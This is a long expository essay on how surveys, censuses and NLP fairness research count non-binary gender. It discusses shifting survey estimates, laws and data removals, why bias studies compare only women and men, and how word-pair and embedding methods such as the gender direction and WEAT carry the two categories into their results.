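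American surveys find a higher share of non-binary people than the Canadian census does. In May 2022, Pew Research Center asked 10,188 adults whether they described themselves as "a man, a woman, nonbinary or in some other way". Pew's *About 5% of young adults in the U.S.* reports a non-binary share of 3.0% among adults under 30, almost nine times the Canadian figure for a similar age group. Some of the gap may be a real difference between the countries. Some may also arise because one person often fills in a census form for the whole household, and a parent may not know what a son or daughter would have answered.

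Pew also asked people to confirm their answers if their stated sex and gender did not match. This check matters because transgender and non-binary people together made up only 1.6% of the adults in the survey. If 1 in 200 of the other respondents had ticked the wrong box by accident and had not been asked to confirm, the figure would have been about 2.1%.

Estimates also differ within one country. Gallup's *LGBTQ Identification in US Rises* (2025) reports that between 1% and 2% of American adults identify as non-binary. *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025), from the Williams Institute at UCLA's law school, counts about 707,000 non-binary adults, or less than 0.3%. Both figures could be correct, because the institute counted only people who identify as transgender, and many non-binary people don't.

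The share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who identified as transgender rose from 0.6% in 2014 to 2.8% in 2022, according to government data cited in the review *Stability and Change in Gender Identity and Sexual Orientation*. Researchers disagree about what has happened since. In *Why Are Fewer Young People Identifying as Trans?*, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann reported that the share of undergraduates in a large annual survey who called themselves neither male nor female fell from 5.2% in 2024 to 3.6% in 2025. The psychologist Jean Twenge then found that the non-binary share of 18- to 22-year-olds in the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey, had dropped from 5% in 2023 to about 2% in 2024.

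SEGM's *Transgender identification in college youth is at an all-time high* disputes this "free fall". SEGM is sceptical of medical transition for minors, so it has no obvious interest in high numbers. It points out that Twenge's drop depends on survey weights, which count some respondents more than others to make the sample resemble the population. Without weights, the non-binary share rose from 3.5% to 3.7%. Weighting raised the number of non-binary respondents from 50 to 70 in 2023 and lowered it from 116 to 62 in 2024. In SEGM's preferred source, a health survey of college students, non-binary identification among undergraduates levelled off in about 2022 but had not fallen by spring 2025. That survey's weakness is that students choose whether to take part, and 70% of those who do are female.

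The political scientist Ryan Burge repeated Twenge's analysis in *The Sharp Decline In Transgender Identification Among Young Adults* and called the decline in transgender identification unequivocal. But Burge used the same survey, so the objection about its weights still applies. Relevant Magazine reports that Twenge has since reviewed more data and still concludes that both transgender and non-binary identification fell after 2023. The evidence that the rise among undergraduates has stopped is stronger than the evidence for a steep fall. Even a real fall in the figures would be hard to interpret because, as Twenge told Fox News, when acceptance declines, fewer people may identify as transgender, or fewer may be willing to say so in a survey.

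### What the public believes

While more young people were calling themselves non-binary, Americans as a whole became more likely to say that sex at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, rather than that the two can differ. The share who said this rose from 54% in 2017 to 56% in 2021 and 60% in 2022 (Pew Research Center, *Americans’ Complex Views on Gender Identity and Transgender Issues*, 2022). It had reached 65% by 2024 (Pew Research Center, *U.S. teens are less likely than adults to know a trans person*) and 67% by November 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Most Americans are uncomfortable with transgender athletes on sports teams*, 2026).

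PRRI, another polling organisation, asks how many genders there are. PRRI's *The Politics of Gender Pronouns and Public Education* reports that the share answering "only two" rose from 59% in 2021 to 65% in 2023. This question is easy to confuse with Pew's, but a trans woman who thinks that everyone is either a man or a woman would be in the majority in PRRI's survey and the minority in Pew's.

Americans' views on whether sex determines gender differ more by party than by age. In 2022, 86% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats told Pew that it does, as did half of adults under 30 and about two-thirds of those over 50. In 2024, 69% of teenagers gave the same answer, so younger generations will not necessarily make this view less common.

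Of the Americans who believed in 2022 that sex determines gender, about a quarter still said that forms and online profiles should offer more than "male" and "female", and half favoured laws to protect trans people from discrimination. Conversely, people can doubt the two categories and still believe the stereotypes about them. FrameWorks Institute's *3 Things to Know about How Americans are Thinking about Gender* (2024), from a group that advises progressive campaigners, reports that younger Americans are less likely than older ones to see gender as a fixed binary, but more likely to think that sex determines character, for example that women are naturally more caring. Someone who thinks this could score high on a test that pairs women with family, whatever they think about the number of genders.

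### Law and official statistics

Courts and parliaments created third gender categories for different reasons. In 2007, Nepal's Supreme Court told the government to recognise a third gender, and India's did the same in 2014 in a case about hijras and other transgender people. Germany added the entry *divers* to its birth register in 2018 for people whose bodies are neither clearly male nor clearly female, and a 2024 law opened it to any adult who makes a declaration. Canada began printing an X in passports for anyone who asked in 2019, and the United States did so in 2021. A researcher who pooled these records under "non-binary" would be combining people classified by their bodies, by their communities and by their own sense of identity.

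Other governments have moved in the opposite direction. Hungary and Slovakia both amended their constitutions in 2025 to recognise only two sexes. In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168 on 20 January 2025. It calls for the federal government to define sex as only male or female, including on passports (Associated Press, 2025). The order describes sex as biological and unchangeable, and its stated rationale is that replacing sex with identity deprives women of sex-based protections. In November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the government to apply the passport rule while a legal challenge continued.

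The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in April 2025 that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. A trans woman is therefore not a woman under the Act, even if she holds a certificate recognising her as female. The judges said it was not their role to define "woman" outside the Act. They also noted that the Act protects trans people separately, under gender reassignment, and that a trans woman can still claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman.

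The American order had a large effect on official data. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) found that 360 federal data collections dropped at least one question on sexual orientation or gender identity between January 2025 and January 2026, mostly on gender identity. Agencies made 83% of the changes through a procedure meant for non-substantive edits, and only 34 collections went through formal notice and public comment. According to NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (2025), the affected surveys include the national surveys of health and of crime victims.

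Some of these changes directly affect the study of bias. The Williams Institute counts 23 data collections that removed gender identity or sexual orientation from questions about the motive for an incident, so victims can no longer report that motive. The removals continued in September 2026, when the government released a survey of civil rights in schools without any data on non-binary students or on bullying over gender identity, as described in the Associated Press' *Trump administration scrubs data on gender-based bullying from school civil rights survey* (2026). A later administration could restore the questions, but it could not collect the data for the missing years. The Williams Institute's 2025 population estimates already relied on surveys from 2021 to 2023.

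### What a changing concept does to a repeated measurement

Suppose that a survey offers two boxes for gender one year and three the next. Some people who used to tick "woman" or "man" will now tick the third box, and the averages for women and men will shift even if nobody's experience has changed. Figures from Statistics Canada give an idea of how much. In a 2019 survey of university teachers and researchers, 11% of men, 20% of women and 41% of non-binary people reported unfair treatment or discrimination. Imagine that the form had offered only two boxes, and that 3 in every 100 people in each box would have preferred a third:

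- men: 0.97 × 11% + 0.03 × 41% = 11.9%
- women: 0.97 × 20% + 0.03 × 41% = 20.6%

With only two boxes on the form, the gap between women and men would have been 8.7 percentage points instead of 9. Adding a third box therefore hardly changes this comparison, even when the share of people who choose it is well above the share in Canada's census. However, the two-box form would have hidden the group with by far the highest rate.

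Trends for the non-binary group are much less reliable. According to SEGM, the share of American students who choose a non-binary label is nearly four times what it was a decade ago. Most of the group's members in 2025 would not have been in it in 2015, so its average could change greatly even if no individual were treated better or worse.

Question wording also affects the figures. Until spring 2015, the college health survey that SEGM uses listed "transgendered" as one possible answer to "What is your gender?", so a trans woman had to choose between that and "female". From autumn 2015, it asked separately whether students identified as transgender. The share recorded as transgender rose from 0.5% in 2015 to 4.7% in 2025, but some of that increase may be due to the new question. The share also depends on the definition, even within a single term. In spring 2025, 4.7% of undergraduates said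 they were transgender, while 6.7% counted as "non-cisgender" when analysts compared each student's sex with two answers about gender and adjusted for the surplus of women. That difference is larger than the one-year drop that Kaufmann reported.

Fairness tests on text depend on words whose use changes over time. English speakers have used "they" for an unknown individual for centuries, but its use for a particular non-binary person became common only in the 2010s. According to Pew, the share of Americans who knew someone who uses gender-neutral pronouns rose from 18% in 2018 to 26% in 2021. A word embedding mixes this use of "they" with the far more frequent plural. If the position of "they" differs between embeddings of texts from 2010 and 2025, the reason may be a change in how often each sense is used rather than a change in opinions of non-binary people.

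The words considered insulting have also changed. "Queer" was mainly a term of abuse before many people adopted it for themselves, while "transgendered", once a neutral option on questionnaires, now offends many of the people it describes. *Queer NLP*, a 2026 survey of research on language technology by Weber, Wang and colleagues, describes studies of Twitter in which many derogatory words became rarer while the overall vocabulary for queer people grew. A researcher who tracked hostility with a fixed list of insults would record a decline, whether hostility had fallen or hostile writers had switched to words not on the list.

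This can affect even words for women and men. One study in the survey found that "partner" and "spouse" have steadily become more common online, most sharply among heterosexual, liberal and better-off users. The people who still write "wife" and "husband" may therefore differ from those who did so fifteen years ago. A test that includes these words could show a stronger stereotype in later text only because writers with weaker stereotypes stopped using them.

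Researchers who repeat a test can keep its categories and words fixed or update them. Long-running studies prefer fixed items because they rule out a new questionnaire or word list as the cause of a change in results. But the words on a fixed list can change meaning, and fixed categories leave out people who no longer recognise themselves in them. Updated items fit current usage but create a break in the series. The Williams Institute, for example, tells readers not to compare its estimates for teenagers over time, because its sources and methods have changed. Weber and colleagues want evaluations that allow for differences over time and between contexts, which favours updating.

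Canada kept its old census question on sex, added the words "at birth", and put a new question on gender next to it. The split between male and female was very close to that of earlier censuses, so the data can still be compared over time. This approach should appeal to people on both sides of the dispute about gender, because it keeps the data on sex that Kathleen Stock and others worry about losing and lets non-binary people answer accurately.

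The same approach works for text. A researcher can run the old word list on both old and new text, and the new list on the new text. Suppose the old list gives a bias score of 0.80 for 2015 and 0.60 for 2025, and the new list gives 0.70 for 2025. Anyone who compared the old list's 2015 score with the new list's 2025 score would report a fall of 0.10, because the change of list hid half of the 0.20 fall measured with the old list. This comparison does not show whether the words on the old list have changed their meaning. To find that out, someone has to read a sample of sentences from each period and check how writers were using those words.

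## Why studies define gender as women and men

Most researchers who measure gender bias have used the same two gender categories throughout, so few have had to choose between old and updated ones. In a binary operationalisation, researchers record gender as one of exactly two values, whatever they believe gender to be. Many accept that there are more than two genders but still compare women with men. Some give good reasons for this, while others only follow earlier papers.

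### How common the choice is

Three teams have surveyed how research papers treat gender. Cao and Daumé (2020), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, coded the assumptions in a random sample of about 150 papers on language technology that mention gender. Devinney and colleagues read 126 papers collected in 2020 on gender bias in language technology, and then 50 newer ones. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, reviewed 598 papers on search engines and recommender systems and found 73 that used gender as a variable.

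| Survey | Papers counted | Share with two genders |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé | 84 that deal with gender as a social category | 92.8% |
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 on gender bias | 93.6% |
| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 on gender bias, from 2020 and 2021 | 82% |
| Pinney and colleagues | 73 on search and recommendation, from 2017 to 2021 | 85% |

The 93.6% understates how rare the exceptions were. Seven of the 126 papers were not counted as binary because they gave too little detail for Devinney and colleagues to tell which genders the authors meant. Of the other 119, all but one used two genders. The exception was by Cao and Daumé, who had criticised two of Daumé's own earlier papers for assuming only two genders. In about half of the papers in each round (49%, then 48%), the authors never explained what they meant by gender, so readers had to work it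 out from the methods.

In 53 of the 73 papers that Pinney and colleagues examined, the gender labels were self-reported. Studies can therefore end up with two categories even when researchers don't guess gender from names or faces, often because the form offers only two options. Some of the remaining papers added a category such as "unisex", but none had one for non-binary people.

The fall from 93.6% to 82% probably reflects a real change, but its size is uncertain. The second round was small, and its papers came from a keyword search, whereas most of the first round's came from an earlier survey's bibliography. All these counts are also out of date, since none includes a paper published after 2021. The criticism was already well established by then. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) reviewed 304 papers and named the treatment of gender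 as binary as the first of the field's four core limitations.

### Practice in 2026

More recent evidence is less complete. Weber and colleagues surveyed only papers that explicitly address queer communities, so their 2026 survey cannot show how often bias researchers in general use two genders. About 30% of the 86 papers study gender-neutral pronouns or neopronouns, which are newly coined pronouns such as xe or ze. Even among the 86, they found many with a binary view of gender, and two papers on translation explicitly left non-binary forms to future work.

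Two papers from the autumn of 2026 are recent examples of the two-gender design. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested whether language models infer a person's gender from things that merely appear in a scene. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Concepts stereotyped as feminine raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%, although walking past a shop is not evidence of a person's gender. The team sorted every answer into female, male or neutral, with no separate category for "non-binary". The neutral category covered refusals and answers that mentioned no gender.

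In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) scored 103,428 English words and phrases in twelve language models and found that more abstract terms have more masculine associations. They defined masculine and feminine with five word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". They also had an AI model classify about 1.2 million faces in online images as male or female.

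The two papers show that some researchers continued to define gender as women and men years after several surveys had criticised the practice, but two papers are too few to show how common it still is.

### Following earlier work

The simplest reason for using two genders is that earlier researchers did. In a 2019 study of languages with grammatical gender, Zhou and colleagues wrote that "we follow the literature and address only binary gender". Dayanık and Padó assumed two categories in 2021 "to be compatible with existing datasets", and added that this "should not be understood as a rejection of non-binary gender". Devinney and colleagues, who quote both papers, disagree and call the assumption a clear rejection.

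That reply seems too strong when applied to a single study. A researcher can leave a group out without denying that it exists, just as a historian can write about women's football without denying that men play. But if nearly every study leaves out the same group for the same reason, hardly anyone measures how systems treat its members, whatever the researchers believe.

Researchers also adopt the two categories by borrowing word lists from earlier work, without arguing for the choice. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested whether image-recognition systems such as CLIP recognise objects equally well next to women and next to men. To compare their results with biases in word embeddings, they built one set of words for women and one for men, "following prior work" by Caliskan and colleagues (2017).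 Chen and colleagues took most of their stereotyped concepts from the same 2017 lists. Those lists came from Implicit Association Tests, a 1990s method in which people sort words by pressing one of two keys. Two categories suited that method, and later studies have kept them even though the systems they test don't sort words with keys.

Earlier results, however many there are, are not evidence that two categories are enough. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, quotes a warning by Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen from their 2014 study of Twitter users that an analysis which starts from "female" and "male" becomes a "house of mirrors", because it cannot reveal that the assumption is wrong. Suppose a researcher sorts 1,000 writers into women and men and finds that the two groups use emotional words at different rates. If 30 of the writers are non-binary,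 the researcher has already placed each of them in one of the two groups, and the result will not show this. More studies of this kind would not reveal whether non-binary writers write differently.

Comparability with earlier studies is a better argument for keeping the categories, since a new word list could change a bias score by itself. This is a good reason to keep the old comparison of women and men, but researchers can also add to it, as Canada's census did with its own categories.

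In practice, researchers gain less comparability from using two genders than the argument implies. Devinney and colleagues sorted the measures of gender bias in the papers they reviewed into more than twenty types, and Stańczak and Augenstein complain of inconsistent metrics and missing baselines. Chen and colleagues put the old concepts into new prompts and scored the answers in a new way, so their main results are not comparable with those from 2017. They could still use the older work to check their labels for all 124 concepts against a WEAT. Comparability is a strong reason to use two genders in a replication or a study of change over time, but a weak one when the prompts and scores are new.

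### Missing data

Some researchers lacked usable data on genders other than women and men. Chang and McKeown explained in 2019 that their method relied on the pronouns "she" and "he", that they could not easily add singular "they", and that they found too few examples of pronouns such as "ze". Swinger and colleagues studied names in the same year, but the available statistics covered only two genders. Hall and colleagues used images that strangers had labelled or captioned. Such descriptions rarely identify anyone as non-binary, and the researchers could not ask the people in the pictures about their gender.

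Researchers can sometimes work around these shortages by using other sources. Devinney and colleagues set out to study gendered associations in news text, with a category for people who were neither women nor men. The news articles hardly mentioned non-binary people, so the category filled with mixed groups of women and men. The team noticed this early and collected text from another source that did mention non-binary people. Cao and Daumé collected 95 documents from Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with the writers' permission. Of the pronouns in these documents, 35% are forms of "they" and 18% are neopronouns.

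Collecting such data has drawbacks. Devinney and colleagues warn that becoming countable can put minorities at risk, even though it may also benefit them, and Weber and colleagues see a privacy risk in publishing speakers' identities alongside recordings of their voices. A small sample also limits what a study can conclude. A researcher who decides against collecting more data for these reasons has a better case than one who never looked for any.

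A lack of data is a convincing reason to leave out non-binary gender only if researchers specify which data they lacked, and it is weakest for data they produce themselves. Chen and colleagues cite "limited available data". That is fair for their prompts, because the 2017 lists contain no shops, sports or jobs that people associate with non-binary people. But the answers came from the models, and the team could have counted, without collecting new data, how often a model named a third gender.

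### Keeping experimental conditions equal

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had a different reason for using two categories in *What the Harm?*. They asked 88 people to correct machine translations from English into Italian, Spanish or German, where many words for people are either masculine or feminine. For each translated sentence, one participant produced a feminine version and another a masculine one. Averaged over six samples of 250 sentences, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes, and the feminine versions needed about three times as much editing. Comparing two conditions that differed only in the required gender let the team attribute the extra work to Google Translate's tendency to use masculine forms by default.

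Adding non-binary forms would have distorted this comparison, because the three languages have no standard ones and people vary in how well they know those in use. A translator might spend five minutes on a non-binary version, two correcting the machine's output and three working out which ending to use. Savoldi and colleagues wanted to measure only the effort of correcting the output, and they would have needed more tools and money to separate it from the effort of choosing a form.

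This justifies the limit for their question of how much more work the system's bias causes for feminine forms than for masculine ones. It would not justify the limit in a study of which users have the most work, because someone who needs a non-binary translation has to spend all five minutes. The problem is also greater for time than for edits, because a person who hesitates over an ending loses time but may still change only one word.

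The team describes the two conditions as feminine and masculine language and says this does not imply a binary view of identity. It also notes that the extra work falls on anyone who uses feminine forms. The study's stated scope is therefore linguistic gender, in the sense used earlier.

### What the formula allows

Sometimes the statistical method prevents a study from including non-binary people. Pinney and colleagues describe a study of book recommendations in which Ekstrand and Kluver accepted non-binary identities as valid, but used a metric and a statistical method that do not work for those identities. Even with better data about the books' authors, they would have needed a new analysis. Pinney and colleagues therefore advise researchers to avoid such methods even when the data contain only two genders.

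Some fairness measures work only for two groups, which explains why a study using one would include only two genders, but researchers choose which measure to use. Devinney and colleagues found that researchers who allow for several races or religions still treat gender as "the binary case". Authors may also describe a two-group measure as a limitation for race but not for gender. When they do, habit is a more likely explanation than mathematics, because the formula is the same in both cases.

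Other technical problems are harder to avoid. Devinney and colleagues discuss two teams that added singular "they" to their experiments in 2020. The language models tended to process the word as a plural, so neither team could interpret the results in the same way as those for "she" and "he". Both teams could still report what went wrong. When a paper mentions only unspecified "technical limitations", readers cannot tell whether its authors tried at all.

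### Women's disadvantage as the subject

Many bias researchers compare women with men because they want to know whether women are worse off. Savoldi and colleagues place their results alongside car safety measures that protect men better and virtual-reality headsets that are too big to wear. Pinney and colleagues praise an audit of whether Spotify's recommendations give female artists less exposure than listeners' own choices do. The audit found that the recommendations gave female artists slightly more. Such a study needs a comparison group, and men are the obvious one if researchers suspect that a system serves men better.

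This is the strongest of the reasons, because it follows from the research question and would hold however many genders there were. It does not establish that the comparison measures what it should. Researchers who rely on it must say whom they count as women, as Devinney and colleagues insist. An audit that sorts artists by first name, for instance, may count some women as men. The reason also supports describing the result modestly, because an audit that finds no difference between women and men has not shown that a system treats every gender equally.

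Some researchers may use two categories because they mean sex, or because they think everyone is either a woman or a man. Critics could argue with such a reason, and Devinney and colleagues, who work from Butler's theory, reject it. But of the 126 papers in their first round, they classed only 12 as relying on a fundamental difference between women and men. In 62, the researchers took the meaning of gender for granted, so readers cannot tell whether they had considered the question or used two categories by default.

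### What an acknowledgement achieves

In about a fifth of the papers in the first round of the survey by Devinney and colleagues, and about a third in the second, the authors acknowledged that gender is not binary but still used two categories. The acknowledgement was usually a sentence or two in a footnote or among the limitations. Sometimes it contradicts the rest of the paper. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that non-binary genders "should be considered in future work", but their definition of gender bias as preference or prejudice "toward one gender over the other" allows for only two genders.

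An acknowledgement is useful if it helps readers understand what the result covers. Hall and colleagues explain that their labels record how strangers perceived the people in the images, that the labels may misgender them, and that the two categories are "reductive". They cite Devinney and colleagues on this point. Readers can conclude that the study concerns perceived gender and provides little evidence about identity. The analysis did not change, though, and the team still left out every image whose label or caption referred to a "person" or "people". This excluded cases where the annotators had not specified a gender.

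Where a paper states its restriction to two genders also matters. Savoldi and colleagues say in their abstract that they compare women and men, so a reader who stops there knows the scope. Chen and colleagues write only of "gender bias" in their abstract and mention the restriction near the end of the paper. Guilbeault and Desikan make clear in their abstract that the pattern concerns men and women, but they discuss causation and language as limitations, not the number of genders.

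Many papers that acknowledge covering only women and men also promise to include other genders in later work. In 2018, Kiritchenko and Mohammad said they planned to extend their work to other genders and gave examples, including agender. Devinney and colleagues prefer this to a general remark that someone should do the work. Unlike such a remark, a stated plan commits specific people, so readers can check whether they carried it out. Seven years after Sun and colleagues left non-binary genders to future work, Chen and colleagues did the same with "inclusive gender evaluation".

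Acknowledging the problem may be a first step towards solving it. Both acknowledgements and inclusive designs became more common between the two rounds of the survey, but the rounds cover different papers, so they cannot show that the same researchers moved from acknowledging the problem to designing inclusive studies. Nine of the 50 newer papers were inclusive at least in theory, and in more than half of those, the authors had difficulty including more than two genders in practice.

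### Larson's four guidelines

Larson asks for more than an acknowledgement. The four guidelines, published in 2017 for anyone who uses gender as a variable in language technology, are:

1. Make the theory of gender explicit.
2. Avoid using gender unless the research question requires it.
3. Explain how people or texts were assigned to gender categories.
4. Respect persons, including those who find it difficult to answer a question about their gender.

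A study with two genders can meet all four. Larson does not prescribe a theory, and thinks that even the folk model may suit a study of how participants understand gender. In a 2016 study of writing by Larson, participants described their gender in an open text box, using eight different labels. Larson then grouped labels such as "F" and "female" as Gender F, and others such as "Cis Male" and "Masculine" as Gender M. Larson admits that the result was still binary, but readers could see how Larson had reached it and criticise it.

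Researchers have largely ignored the first guideline. In the survey by Devinney and colleagues, the share of papers without a clear definition of gender was almost the same in the second round as in the first, although the newer papers appeared at least three years after the guidelines.

The second guideline hardly restricts bias research. When a reviewer worried that it might discourage people from checking their systems for bias, Larson replied that gender is a necessary category for such checks, as long as researchers follow the other guidelines from the start. The guideline restricts other kinds of research more. Of the 73 papers on search and recommendation, 21 used gender to personalise results and 7 tried to predict it. Pinney and colleagues advise against both practices.

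Researchers follow the third guideline best, at least in its simplest form. Devinney and colleagues could identify the proxy for gender in all but 11 of the 126 older papers and 2 of the 50 newer ones. Guilbeault and Desikan list their five word pairs and name the model that classified the faces, so others could repeat the procedure. A clear procedure can still be a poor one, as in a 2010 study that Larson describes. Rao and colleagues found Twitter users through sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for women or men, assigned them a gender on that basis, and then tried to predict the same gender from their tweets.

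The fourth guideline barely applies to a list of words, but it matters when researchers classify people. Larson calls people's own answers the "gold standard". Nobody can obtain those for a million faces from an image search, so a study like Guilbeault and Desikan's can at best record how a classifier labels them. Guilbeault and Desikan could state this limitation in one sentence.

Lack of space is a poor excuse for not explaining how a study defines gender. Larson suggests that a few sentences may be enough, or a supplement if a conference allows only eight pages, and asks peer reviewers to expect this explanation. In 2020, a workshop on gender bias in language technology required all authors to state which harms they were studying and who suffers them, and had scholars from the humanities and social sciences review the statements. Devinney and colleagues single out a 2021 paper by Falenska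 and Çetinoğlu on the titles of Wikipedia articles. Falenska and Çetinoğlu compared only women and men, but they explained exactly why and returned throughout the paper to how non-binary people could be included.

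## How pairs and scales carry the two categories into the result

Most measures of gender bias in text subtract a figure for one gender from a figure for another, so they compare only two genders, however clearly a study explains why it compares women with men. Researchers will get the same score from the same words whether they believe in two genders or many. The two categories enter the result through the matched words that researchers choose, the line that a program draws between those words, and the difference that it reports.

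### Matched word pairs

A matched pair consists of two words that ideally differ only in gender, such as "she" and "he". Researchers use pairs because closeness to one gendered word is weak evidence of bias. In a word embedding, "nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to people. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) treats a difference between the two distances as the sign of bias. Subtracting one distance from the other removes what "woman" and "man" have in common and leaves what separates them.

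Pairing words works only for a word with a counterpart. A researcher could pair "they" with "she", but the two words also differ in number, because "they" is usually plural. Pairing "xe" with "she" would mix differences in gender with differences in word frequency. According to *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), "she" and "he" are well represented in the text that language models learn from, while neopronouns and gender-neutral pronouns are rare.

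The standard lists contain no such pairs. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) gathers 23 pairs from three influential studies, each pairing a word for women or girls with one for men or boys. *GKnow* (2026), which studies how language models process gender, keeps to two grammatical genders partly because its models rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. It acknowledges that this choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary identities. The rarity of those pronouns is itself a fact about the models, but a she–he comparison does not measure it.

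Some languages don't have separate pronouns for "he" and "she". Finnish uses *hän* for both, so "He was timid" and "She was timid" have the same translation. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) describes how this interfered with a test that compared a model's response to the two sentences. Any measure would show no difference between them, however strong the stereotypes of Finnish speakers.

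### The gender direction

A single pair can mislead, since "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs into one line, in three steps:

1. They subtracted the numbers for one word in each pair from the numbers for the other: she − he, mother − father, Mary − John and so on.
2. They scaled the ten differences to the same length.
3. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which data vary most, to find the direction that the differences had most in common.

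One direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than any direction did in sets of random numbers. They called it the gender direction, *g*. To measure bias, they took words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations, and averaged their overlap with *g*:

DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|^c over all neutral words w

The researcher chooses c, which sets how much the size of a word's overlap matters. With c = 1, a word counts in proportion to its overlap, and the average across 327 occupations was 0.08. With c = 0, any overlap, however small, counts as 1.

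The team then tried to remove the bias in two steps. The first, "neutralise", deletes the part of a neutral word's vector that lies along *g* and rescales the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "she" and "he" are mirror images on either side of the line's zero point, and that "nurse" has a similarity of 0.32 to "she" and 0.02 to "he". After neutralising, it could have a similarity of 0.18 to both. The second step, "equalise", adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. American crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before the procedure and 6% after it. Given "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the adjusted one "physician".

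"Neutral" here means equally female and male. The program treats every word as neutral unless it is on a list of gender-specific words. The basic list has 218 entries, including "beard", "stallion" and "lesbian", but no word for a gender other than female or male. If "non-binary" were in the vocabulary, the program would therefore treat it as neutral, like "shoes", one of the team's examples.

The mathematics also works with more than two gender categories. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote their procedure for sets of any size and noted that gender might need more than one dimension. The set "she, he, they" would give three points, which generally span a plane rather than a line. The restriction to two categories came from the word lists, so another team could change it without inventing a new method.

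*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) applies the approach, originally made for embeddings, to large language models. It extracts a gender direction from the models and checks it by sorting first names into two groups. The sorting tests whether the direction captures the models' distinction between women's and men's names, and the paper states that it is not meant to predict anyone's gender identity. The test cannot show whether the models make any further distinctions.

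### Two groups that both score zero

Suppose that the invented career and family example has two more groups, P and Q, with these average similarities:

| Names | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Women's | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Group P | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Group Q | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Group P's names rarely appear in the text, so the embedding contains little information about them. Group Q's names are common and appear about equally often with work and with home. Both groups score zero, even though only Group Q has the balance that a fairness researcher might hope for.

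Comparing the groups with men does not help, because the gap is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10 for both P and Q. On this measure, both groups are halfway between women and men. A researcher could therefore add names used by non-binary people to a WEAT, find a score near zero, and report that the embedding contains no stereotype about them, when it contains almost no information about them.

Group Q needs no correction on this measure, but group P needs more text. Until someone finds it, a system built on the embedding may serve group P badly. *Do They Understand Them?* links the rarity of neopronouns in training data to lower accuracy and more misgendering.

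Researchers can test directly whether a model lacks a meaningful representation of a gender identity, without using an opposite term. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) does this for transgender and gender-diverse identities, using nouns unrelated to people as a baseline. If a model is less likely to produce an identity term than one of these nouns, even in a sentence about a person, it has barely learned to use the term.

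### Reporting each association separately

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, propose publishing the parts of a WEAT along with the total. Their Multilevel Embedding Association Test has three levels:

1. The usual effect size, which combines both targets and both attributes.
2. An effect size for each target alone, such as whether women's names are closer to career words or to family words.
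3. The four average similarities, with a measure of how much they vary.

They reran the career and family test of Caliskan and colleagues on the same GloVe embeddings. Men's names had a similarity of 0.18 to career words and 0.16 to family words, while women's names had similarities of 0.09 and 0.23. Subtracting the family score from the career score gives 0.02 for men's names and −0.14 for women's names, so women's names account for seven-eighths of the total gap of 0.16. At the second level, only the link between women and family was statistically significant.

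When career is compared with family for each gender separately (Level 2), the embedding associates women more with family than with career, but it does not associate men more with career than with family. The famous effect size of 1.81 can be misread as showing both. Men do have an advantage when the genders are compared on career alone (Level 3), where men's names are twice as close to career words as women's names are.

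The same paper's tests on race include a real case that resembles group P. African American names had average similarities between −0.01 and 0.02 to both pleasant and unpleasant words, compared with 0.08 to 0.18 for European American names. The tests found no significant link between African American names and either attribute. The effect sizes were still large, from 1.28 to 1.49, and a reader would naturally infer from them that the embedding links African American names with unpleasantness. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that the names were too rare in the training text, and suggest adding more representative text instead of deleting text that seems biased.

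The test fixes much of the problem with P and Q. Level 3 would show 0.05 and 0.05 for one and 0.35 and 0.35 for the other. Level 2 would not distinguish them, because it is also a difference, but it does let a researcher test one group without naming an opposite, so non-binary people would not have to be contrasted with women, men or both.

A low similarity is still ambiguous, since a common word can also be far from career and family words if people use it in other contexts. Counting how often the word occurs would distinguish rare words from common ones. In some models, researchers can learn little from the similarities because they barely vary. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the averages were all between 0.97 and 0.99, whatever the words. The test also doesn't supply missing vocabulary. It needs at least eight words for each group, and its standard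 form still has two targets and two attributes. A researcher who enters women's and men's names will learn more about those two groups but nothing about a third.

### The result depends on the pair

Even a researcher interested only in women and men has to decide which word pair represents them. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) scored 320 professions separately with each of the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues. If the pairs were interchangeable, a profession that leaned female with one would lean female with the others.

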